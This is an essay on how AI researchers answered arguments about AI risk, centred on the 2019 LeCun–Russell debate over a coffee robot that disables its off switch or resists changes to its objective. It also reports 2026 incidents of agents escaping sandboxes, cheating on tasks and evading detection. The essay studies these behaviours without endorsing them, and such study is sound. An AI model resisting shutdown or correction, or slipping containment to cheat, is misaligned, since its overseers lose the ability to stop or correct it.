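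Yorick Wilks, a British AI researcher who specialised in language, made the fullest case against Bostrom's expertise. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he called the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical work or philosophical analysis. He thought philosophers such as Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett had done AI good by questioning its methods, but he expected anyone who declared a technology dangerous to know it well. He said Joseph Weizenbaum had warned people about his conversation program ELIZA, "but at least he built it first".

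Wilks compares Bostrom's machine to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and finds in the book "a boyhood attraction to monsters". His evidence includes the passage about monsters and girls in torn dresses, which Bostrom had reprinted as a warning against that kind of thinking. Bostrom had also complained about such comparisons in *A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom, 2015), where he finds it bizarre that people bring up science fiction whenever they discuss the future of machine intelligence.

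A resemblance to HAL does not make Bostrom's argument wrong. Wilks has a better objection to its technical examples, such as protein folding and self-copying space probes. He says most readers can't judge them, and he doubts that Bostrom fully understands them either. Such details can make a scenario seem more plausible than it is.

Some of Wilks's other criticisms are less careful. He says that Bostrom does not explain why a machine able to override its programming would keep a fixed goal, but Bostrom argues that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can expect fewer of them if it changes that goal, and so has a reason to keep it. Wilks also calls the takeoff equation "decorative" and doubts that anyone could integrate its terms over time, although Bostrom's worked examples have exact solutions.

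Wilks noticed Yudkowsky's influence on the book, although he misnamed coherent extrapolated volition as "Controlled Extrapolated Volition". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel went further and reviewed Bostrom and Yudkowsky together. Readers like these could see where many of the book's ideas came from, even though a university press had published it. Wilks was still concerned about AI, and ended by endorsing a warning that it could make existing threats to human survival faster, cheaper and deadlier without ever becoming smarter than people.

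### Researchers who said nothing in public

Most AI researchers never published an opinion on *Superintelligence*. Conitzer assumed that most of them shrugged and went back to work, but he did not claim to have asked them. The book's public critics were unusual in having strong views and a platform, and several were among the most senior people in the field.

Of the 193 fellows Etzioni polled, 74 put superintelligence more than 25 years away or said it would never come, and 113 didn't reply. The share of all fellows who held that view could therefore have been anywhere from 38 per cent, if none of the 113 agreed, to 97 per cent, if all of them did. Fellows are also mostly established researchers, so even a complete set of answers would have shown little about the views of younger people entering machine learning at the time.

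Lists of famous names also cannot show how common a view is among researchers. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, answered a sceptic's list with a list of prominent researchers who had expressed concern. It showed that some people in the field were worried about AI, but it included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements.

Researchers who kept quiet might have rejected the argument, accepted it but feared for their reputations, or never come across it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a much later survey, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make researchers more worried, or those who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

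## How AI researchers answered Human Compatible and the coffee robot

Yorick Wilks complained that Bostrom did not know enough about the technology he called dangerous. Critics could not say the same of Russell, whose textbook had taught AI to many of them. They argued mostly about whether engineers would ever build the machines he warned of. The fullest record of that argument is a Facebook debate between professors from the autumn of 2019, around the time *Human Compatible* came out. It survives largely because Ben Pace, a forum user, copied it to LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

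### The article that began it

The thread started with a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece that neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. He had recently shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning.

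Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They write that intelligence does not produce that drive any more than horns do. Orangutans are clever and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun worry more about weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

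Bostrom could accept much of this, since the claim that intelligence can serve any goal is close to his orthogonality thesis. The argument is weakest where it treats evolution as the only source of self-preservation. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a machine may also protect itself because it has a job to finish, and Zador and LeCun did not mention that argument. A commenter named Elliot Olds pointed this out at once, giving the example of an AI that resists shutdown because its goal is to make money on the stock market. He added that he had never seen LeCun answer the point directly.

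### Russell's coffee robot and LeCun's replies

Russell then joined in, presenting the coffee robot as a toy Markov decision process. In this version, the robot has a button that switches off the human, and its best plan includes pressing it, however small the chance that the human will switch the robot off. Russell wrote that nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

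Russell's example works as a reply to the article, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that self-preservation has to come from evolution or deliberate design. But he chose conditions in which pressing the button carries no penalty and always works, so the example doesn't show how often real machines would face anything similar.

Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five. The first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself and anyone can turn it off. That is true of Russell's robot, which has no more reward to collect, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop the robot on the way. The argument also fails if the robot has a permanent job. Suppose the robot fetches coffee every morning and values each day's coffee at 99 per cent of the previous day's. Its total expected reward is then 1/(1 – 0.99), or 100 coffees,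 so after today's delivery it still has 99 coffees' worth of reward to protect.

LeCun then wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. A large enough penalty for touching the off switch does stop the coffee robot from disabling it, and Russell would not dispute this. But he doubted whether designers could define what to penalise, and LeCun gave no example of a safeguard that readers could try to break.

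LeCun also said that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected problems appeared, much as education and laws reshape what people want. This is his best reply, because regular correction can make an incomplete objective workable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved under certain conditions. But LeCun assumed that the robot would accept the correction, which Russell's example called into question. If a new term would make coffee less likely, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has the same reason to block the change as to block the off switch.

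His other two replies argue that people could defeat a dangerous machine. Even a superintelligent machine has a body or a building that people can attack, he wrote, and a virus can kill a person despite having no intelligence. He also claimed that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The point about physical weakness is reasonable, and that weakness makes the robot more likely to fail. The claim about specialised machines is much too strong. General-purpose language models have since overtaken many programs written for a single language task, and in some contests attack is easier than defence, however specialised the defender. The second machine would also need an objective, which its designers could get wrong in the same way.

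None of the five replies denies that the robot in Russell's model would press the button. LeCun, for example, wrote that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where engineers could build superintelligence but were "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards".

Some of the tension came from an earlier *Vanity Fair* interview, in which Russell said that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms. LeCun quoted the passage in the thread and said that Russell had called him stupid. Russell had also told the magazine that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, which is a broader claim than his toy model can support.

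### Whether killing is the best plan

Zador questioned the assumption that switching off the human was optimal. He argued that people might retaliate against a robot that was not omnipotent, or might have built protector robots at least as well armed. An omnipotent robot would have endless gentler ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He therefore thought that the situations in which killing everyone is the best plan were "close to a set of measure 0", a mathematical term meaning that they almost never occur.

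Russell answered sarcastically, comparing Zador to someone who says that 2 + 2 is not 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He also found the protector robots "frankly terrifying", and pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

To put Zador's options into the coffee model, we can assume that people would switch the robot off 10 per cent of the time, that attacking them would provoke retaliation that stops it 20 per cent of the time, and that the force field is free and always works.

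| Robot's plan | Chance that the coffee arrives | Can people still stop the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | Yes |
| Attack the people who might use it | 0.80 | Only by fighting back |
| Put a force field around the switch | 1.00 | No |

Zador is right that killing people is a bad plan, and it is now the worst of the three. But the best plan, which came from his own suggestion, still leaves people unable to stop the robot. Zador was arguing against extinction as a strategy, while Russell was mainly concerned about the loss of control.

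Zador later compared the killer robot to answering 642 and –638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, an answer that is correct but neither natural nor likely. But in Russell's example, leaving the switch alone delivers less coffee, and an optimiser picks the highest-scoring plan even if it is strange. Zador's reply would be a good one if all the plans were equally good for the robot, because the strange ones would then be a small minority.

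LeCun replied that cars without brakes would kill people too, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He added that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. In the coffee model, the instrumental motive is weak when little is at stake, as LeCun suggests, but it grows with the reward. Orangutans may have little to gain from dominating others.

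### Value alignment and Facebook's click objective

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She considered value alignment, the problem of getting a machine's objectives to match human values, an essential part of designing such a robot. She called it a research challenge and did not think it was easy, but she asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values.

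Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, replied that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell's answer was that people build such machines all the time. He gave three examples:

- Social media companies choose content to maximise clicks.
- Google trained photo-labelling software to make as few errors as possible in total, which treats all errors as equally bad. In 2015 the software labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and his friend as gorillas.
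- Fossil fuel companies maximise profit. (Russell credits this comparison to the inventor Danny Hillis.)

Rossi and Russell disagreed less than it seemed, since both thought alignment was necessary and unsolved. Rossi expected a mixture of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to get closer to a solution. Russell thought it was hopeless to try to work out the right values in advance and install them, and he wanted to change how the field builds AI.

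LeCun then wrote that what matters is being able to change objectives quickly when problems appear, and he gave his employer, Facebook, as an example. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell replied that this supported his own argument, because Facebook had abandoned the objective for being wrong. Competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in side effects appearing and people correcting them.

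Russell and LeCun were each right about a different part of LeCun's earlier case. The episode is strong evidence against the idea that only stupid people install bad objectives. It supports the idea that people can replace bad objectives, although by LeCun's dates the correction took years, and he was hardly a neutral witness. It provides no evidence about a machine that might resist being changed, because Facebook's software had no way to resist. Russell saw the company as the obstacle, because its pursuit of profit meant that outsiders could not switch the system off.

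LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody founded the oil companies to endanger humanity, yet in his account they anticipated global warming five decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. The reply is strong for anyone who considers climate change an existential threat, though Russell himself hedged with "existential or near-existential". LeCun had already conceded part of this point when he wrote that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and that this is a more immediate existential threat than AI.

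### What Bengio thought divided them

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, acted as a moderator. He said the whole dispute was about whether people could handle the gap between what they value and what machines pursue. He thought it reasonable to expect that they could, but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

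With 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction would mean an average of 7.7 million deaths, without counting future generations. Two people could accept that figure and still disagree about how much research it justifies. But LeCun never gave a probability, and much of what he wrote implies he thought the danger far smaller, so Bengio may have made the two sides look closer than they were.

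Bengio, who described himself as unafraid of the research challenges, also raised the most specific technical objection in the thread. LeCun had suggested that if AI became clever enough to defeat human attempts to set its objectives, people could use equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators are biased, and that if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator trains against it, the generator ends up producing the same kind of output repeatedly. A machine that trains hard against a fixed judge learns what that judge rewards, which may not be what people wanted.

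LeCun then listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives, must do so when harm appears, and should have an easy way to do it through training. He thought they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. That is a fair summary of their disagreement, which concerns engineering and human behaviour far more than mathematics. Bengio answered that the risk grows with power. Smarter agents can more easily exploit a badly written rule, and their mistakes do more damage, so people have less time to react.

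LeCun also objected that AI programs of the day learned in advance and then carried out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. Without even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that his argument covered any system that optimises a fixed objective, whatever its design. LeCun's distinction still matters, because a program that has learned by trial and error does not necessarily pursue its reward the way the coffee robot pursues its objective.

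The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) brought the dispute to a wider audience and described the coffee robot as essentially Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. It also presented the opposing view of Ernest Davis, who had reviewed *Superintelligence*, and Gary Marcus. They compared worrying about such robots now to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have helped more. The article reported that many experts put the chance of a robot catastrophe very close to zero, but it named none of them, and the AI authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had been less reassuring.

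### Alex Turner's criticism

In 2019 Alex Turner was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence, and he wished he had finished in time to send a paper to the participants in the debate. He later called the debate "really, really confused" and would not recommend the thread to a newcomer. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he did not think anyone had changed their mind.

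Turner mainly complained that nobody in the debate had asked a well-defined question. Whether seeking power is the best plan depends on the environment and the objective. Since people are unsure which objective a future machine will have, he thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power would be the best plan, or that a machine would learn to seek power.

For example, suppose a machine can end up in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and its objective gives each state a random score drawn in the same way. The chance that being switched off scores highest is 1/4, so three-quarters of objectives give the machine a reason to stay on. With 99 other states instead of three, the share rises to 99 per cent. This supports Russell's intuition without relying on the coffee example. But engineers do not draw objectives at random, and Turner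 credited LeCun and Zador with raising this point by asking why an objective that people choose must reward power.

Turner has since become critical of the framework both sides use. He now thinks it is a mistake to say that a reward specifies a trained system's goal, because in his view rewards only shape the system's habits during training. If so, the solution to an MDP is a poor guide to the goals a trained machine will have. That weakens both Russell's example as a forecast and the grounds for LeCun's confidence that designers can protect people by adding terms to the objective.

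### Mitchell, Leslie and Dihal on the book

The published reviews of *Human Compatible* raised different questions from the thread. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, disputed Russell's idea of intelligence in an October 2019 newspaper essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She criticized his imagined climate-control system, which decides to restore carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If machines ever became generally intelligent, which she expected to take decades or centuries, she thought they would develop their objectives along with their common sense by living in human society, rather than have people "insert" them.

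She also doubted that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed. She quoted Douglas Hofstadter, who had asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons perform rapid calculations, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter was partly right about language models, which often make mistakes when they do long sums without tools. But they can also write a short program or call a calculator, which lets them combine general ability with a computer's speed at arithmetic.

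Mitchell's claim about values is harder to settle, and she admitted that she could not prove it. Russell doesn't seem to have replied to her directly, but his answer to Rodney Brooks also applies here: a machine can understand what people care about without caring itself. This answers Mitchell only partly, because she denies that understanding and caring would develop separately. Highly intelligent people can be indifferent to others, which is some evidence against her. Today's language models are evidence for part of her view, because they pick up much of their behaviour from human culture rather than from an objective that someone wrote down.

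David Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI, reviewed the book for *Nature* and was the most hostile of the three. He called Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Russell defines a rational agent as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Leslie thought this definition was blinkered and led to absurd examples in which "one struggles to identify any intelligence", such as machines that cure cancer and clean the oceans, and a domestic robot that roasts the family cat for a hungry child.

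Leslie is right that these machines lack something most people would include in intelligence, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on calling them intelligent. A machine that is extremely good at achieving its objectives would be dangerous with a bad objective even if everyone agreed to call it stupid. Leslie's objection is stronger as a question about which systems people are likely to build, since a machine that could redesign ocean chemistry would probably have learned a great deal about what people want.

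Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher who studied stories about intelligent machines, liked the book much more. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), she praised Russell's clear explanations and humour. Like the Slate Star Codex reviewer, she found the book surprisingly down-to-earth for its subject. However, the sentence she quotes as Russell's confusing definition of intelligence is actually his definition of a *beneficial* machine, one whose actions can be expected to achieve human objectives.

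Dihal's main complaint was that too many people were already writing about superintelligence and not enough about algorithmic injustice and other present harms. She thought a climate disaster or a world war was far more likely than superintelligence to ruin her children's generation, though she gave no estimate for either.

Dihal's review describes the chapter of *Human Compatible* in which Russell answers sceptics. He starts with easy targets, such as the argument that calculators haven't taken over the world, and goes on to the claim that AI will have no destructive emotions unless people build them in, which is close to what Zador and LeCun had argued. He ends by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests getting "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary aspects of the problem. Dihal accepted this, as long as the number of people stayed small. She wanted Russell to discuss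 how much of the field's money and attention the work deserves. The comparison with climate change that he and Dafoe had made in 2016 justifies doing some work now, but leaves that question open.

### A critic's standing and a disputed conclusion

The change of author from Bostrom to Russell removed the objection that the author didn't understand machine learning. Dihal introduced Russell as one of the field's leading academics since the late 1980s, who had pioneered inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from what they do) and educated generations of researchers. In the Facebook thread, Russell told colleagues to "check the textbook!", meaning his own, for evidence that AI assumes fixed objectives. LeCun and Zador accused him of describing a fantasy world, but not of failing to understand machine learning.

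Russell's standing did not persuade these researchers of his conclusion. LeCun, who had equal standing, rejected it entirely. Mitchell grouped Russell and Bostrom together as members of a "superintelligentsia", so she saw Russell's version of the argument as a repeat of Bostrom's. LeCun's remark about angels repeated the complaint Etzioni had made about Bostrom's talk in 2016, that the danger was speculative.

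Russell did get a technical argument with his peers about penalties, discriminators and the difference between training and acting, whereas much of the criticism of Bostrom had been about whether he should be speaking at all. Russell's standing in the field may explain the difference, but he had also brought them a model in their own notation and attacked their working methods, and either might have provoked such a discussion whoever wrote it. A few famous people in one thread and three reviewers, only one of them a computer scientist, are also too small a group to represent the field.

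### Bengio and LeCun on goals in 2026

By 2026 Bengio, who had earlier been a moderator, was making the coffee-robot argument himself, in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*. He had also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI. Bengio argues that language models may also resist shutdown because they learn to imitate human writing, and people write constantly about staying alive and in control. Russell's model doesn't include this cause. If Bengio is right, exposure to human culture, which Mitchell expected to restrain a machine, can also teach it to resist shutdown.

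In a keynote at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio called for a fundamental shift away from goal-driven AI that imitates people, according to DQ India's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact*. LeCun answered in a post that a blog, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces. LeCun says Bengio wants AI to make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give it dangerous drives. LeCun recommends "the exact opposite". He writes that no system can do anything useful without an objective, so designers should build machines that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails the machines cannot break.

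Both men consider today's language models intrinsically unsafe. LeCun thinks so because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. In 2019 he had cited much the same feature as reassurance, writing that AI systems could not spontaneously deviate because they acted without regard to an objective. The two statements are compatible, since a photo labeller has far less human behaviour to copy than a language model does. But they show that, even in LeCun's view, a system can lack an objective and still be unsafe.

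LeCun's proposal is close to what Russell calls the standard model, with guardrails added. The guardrails would help, but only with the things they cover. Suppose a machine divides 10 units of a resource between *x*, *y* and *z*, and the true value is √x + √y + √z. The best division gives each a third and is worth 5.48. A machine told to maximise *x* alone gives it everything, which is worth 3.16. With a guardrail that keeps *y* at 3 or more, the machine chooses x = 7, y = 3 and z = 0, which is worth 4.38. The guardrail cuts the loss from 42 per cent to 20 per cent, but *z* still gets nothing because no guardrail covers it. LeCun's machine would be built so that it had to obey its guardrails, but people would still have to think of every guardrail it needed.

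Bengio's design, which he calls Scientist AI, is meant to separate knowledge from goals. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome. The training data would mark verified facts differently from people's claims, so that users could ask for the system's estimate of what is true instead of what a person would say. LeCun's objection that every useful system has an objective is partly a dispute over the word "objective". Bengio's predictor is trained for accuracy, but it isn't supposed to have goals for what happens in the world. Asked about the coffee errand, it would report a 90 per cent chance of success if the robot leaves its off switch alone and 100 per cent if the robot disables it, and a person would choose between the two.

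However, people want machines that act, and a predictor is less obviously harmless once someone connects it to a robot. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin (2026) presents Bengio's newer work as a way to turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals, although he had felt desperate about the problem three years earlier.

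Bengio and LeCun also disagreed that year about actual incidents involving AI agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September, Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies run such agents. LeCun made the remark in an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). By then he had left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start AMI Labs.

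A flaw in a sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it tried to. Better containment might still have prevented the incidents, which fits LeCun's 2019 argument about the physical weakness of machines. He also argued that year that only in a fantasy world would great technical skill be combined with inadequate safeguards. That argument holds up less well, because some of the most capable engineers in the field had built agents that did serious things nobody intended.

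LeCun would say that people are finding and fixing these faults, as they did with aircraft. Speaking in Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than a jet. According to Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, he argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a machine able to dominate humanity could not appear suddenly. Gradual progress gives engineers more chances to learn from failures, but it protects people only if the failures stay visible and the machines stay correctable. Agents that try to avoid detection make both less certain.

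## How AI researchers answered writing from the forums

LeCun, Mitchell and Etzioni were arguing with two professors, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. Before 2014, AI researchers who came across the same ideas usually got them from people without a university post, or second-hand from films and popular books. Comparing those researchers' answers with the later ones gives only a rough idea of what Superintelligence and Human Compatible changed, because AI also improved a great deal over the same years.

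### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 the president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part, but Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich did, so at least two of Bostrom's critics at the 2016 conference had considered the subject years before his book.

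Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel was sceptical overall that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group of members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel also saw value in research on checking how complex systems behave. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

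The chairs mention the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and popular novels and films. They do not mention Yudkowsky or Omohundro, whose paper on AI drives had appeared the year before, and they do not discuss instrumental convergence. The panel rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, but its interim report does not address much of the rest of the case made on the forums.

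Kurzweil, who was famous for predicting a mostly happy technological singularity, overshadowed the forum writers, and outsiders often took Yudkowsky for his follower. The science journalist John Horgan made this mistake when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and he recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation went badly. Some researchers who dismissed "the singularity" may never have come across Yudkowsky's argument.

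About five years after the panel, Bart Selman, who had chaired it with Horvitz, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. His memory of the panel suggests that it mattered who gave the warnings. But progress in the technology may also explain some of the receptiveness among researchers that is credited to *Superintelligence*.

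### Ben Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel knew the forum writers far better than most of the panel did. He founded the conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was trying to build an AGI system. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his project, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. In 2010, supporters of the institute filled the comments on his blog with warnings that his work could kill everyone. One wrote that going ahead without being completely certain it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

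Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered them. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but not that it probably would. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and could not find a clear argument for the stronger claim, so he put one together himself:

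1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may quickly drift away from them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level will quite probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine was provably friendly at the start, this will very probably end badly for people.

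Goertzel found the first claim plausible. He doubted the second, because human values have kept changing and already take many forms. He thought the very fast takeoff in the third was possible, but only after gradual progress that people would notice. He did not think anyone could yet estimate the odds in the fourth. Some LessWrong readers objected that he had misstated the second claim. They worried that programmers would fail to give a machine roughly human values in the first place.

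The argument supports a confident conclusion only if one is very confident in each of its four steps. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. That is well short of "highly likely", but most people would still find a risk that large worrying. Goertzel's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the institute's certainty than to its concern about the risk.

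Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on physical theories that scientists may revise, and nobody knew how to turn "friendly to humans" into a mathematical goal. He wanted researchers to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour and ethics, and then decide what to do next. The institute's supporters feared that one of these systems might take off before researchers had learned enough. Companies have since built and studied systems far more capable than an artificial toddler without a sudden takeoff. This supports Goertzel's view, but it doesn't establish that the next system will be as safe to study.

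He replied because the commenters were hostile, and he might not have answered milder comments. But his best point was that nobody had set out the premises, which academic writing is supposed to do.

### Alexander Kruel's questions to researchers

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, began emailing AI researchers and posting their replies on the site. He asked when machines would reach human level, how fast they might then improve, and how likely human extinction was if someone built a self-improving AI that was not provably safe. He eventually published exchanges with about three dozen people, most of them in AI or nearby fields. Some had already heard of the Singularity Institute. The table gives four people's answers to the early version of the questions.

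| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI | Vastly superhuman AI within five years of that | Extinction from badly built AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2050 | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | In 100 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes, a veteran of AI research | Rejected the question | 0 | 0 |

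Nilsson gave a low estimate of the chance of extinction even though he thought superhuman AI would very probably follow soon after human-level AI. He took "human-level" to mean able to do 80 per cent of human jobs, and may have been picturing machines that carry out work people give them. He called LessWrong's goals extremely important but complained that such sites mostly reached people who already agreed with them. He also recommended an article by Omohundro and wanted a little more money spent on safety, with the amount growing as AGI got closer.

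Hayes thought the idea of extinction by AI was ludicrous. He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly boffin who answers questions and wants nothing else. LessWrong readers replied that a machine that cares only about answering a hard question has a reason to seize more computers to work on it. People could build either kind of superintelligent question-answering program, one that stops when it runs out of time or one that treats a lack of computing power as another obstacle.

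Some readers suspected that the sceptics did not know the mathematical theory of ideal learning machines, which shows how a program could in principle search through every possible strategy. Hayes replied that he knew the theory and thought it had little to do with practical AI. William Uther, another respondent, knew some of it well and concluded from it that AI is hard. Ignorance of the theory therefore can't explain their views. They may still not have known Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, as one reader suggested. Kruel had read Omohundro and was not convinced, so he doubted that reading the argument would change many minds.

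The wording of the questions also caused trouble. Paul Christiano, then a LessWrong commenter, thought the questions were loaded and feared they would make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments. Several respondents objected to the phrase "human-level intelligence", because machines were already better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Kruel asked instead about AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also stopped asking how important it was to make AI "provably friendly". Pei Wang had compared requiring such proof to asking the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one, and J. Storrs Hall had compared it to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin.

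Uther answered both an old and a revised set of questions, so his answers are a small test of whether wording matters. He called several of the old questions badly specified and found a new one, on automating science, much clearer. The better wording led him to give a more useful answer, but he remained sceptical and suggested that humans might already be close to the best possible problem solvers for the effort they put in.

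Many researchers gave no answer that could be published. Alongside one set of three published interviews, Kruel listed replies from 11 others who had declined or wanted their answers kept private. Several said the subject was outside their expertise, one cited an employer's policy, and one offered to say more in a bar. Only one or two dismissed the subject itself. For a later study, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, emailed AI researchers a conventional academic invitation that did not mention AI safety, and the response rate was still very low. Researchers ignore a great deal of email, so those who didn't answer a stranger from a forum had not necessarily rejected the forum's ideas.

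### Holden Karnofsky and the case for academic style

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was neither an AI researcher nor a forum writer. In June 2010, he wrote in GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He judged the argument separately from the organisation, which many critics did not do.

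He explained himself at length in a 2012 post on LessWrong. He argued that the institute assumed advanced AI would pursue goals of its own, whereas people might build it as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to them. He also complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Readers voted the post among the highest-rated on the site, so they were at least willing to reward a well-argued attack. The tool objection addresses the argument itself, while the complaint about endorsements matters mainly to people who can't judge the argument and have to rely on those who can.

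Luke Muehlhauser wanted that kind of recognition. In 2011, before he became the institute's director, he described on LessWrong how it could publish in mainstream journals by adopting their style and engaging with their literature. Publishing there could earn it credibility with scholars who would never read a blog. A paper with stated premises would also have answered Goertzel's complaint.

The objections to peer-reviewed publication were largely practical. A small institute that spends months getting one article through review has less time to work on the problem, and it may have to cut whatever the referees find strange. Even then, few researchers in the field might read the result, as had happened with Good's 1965 article.

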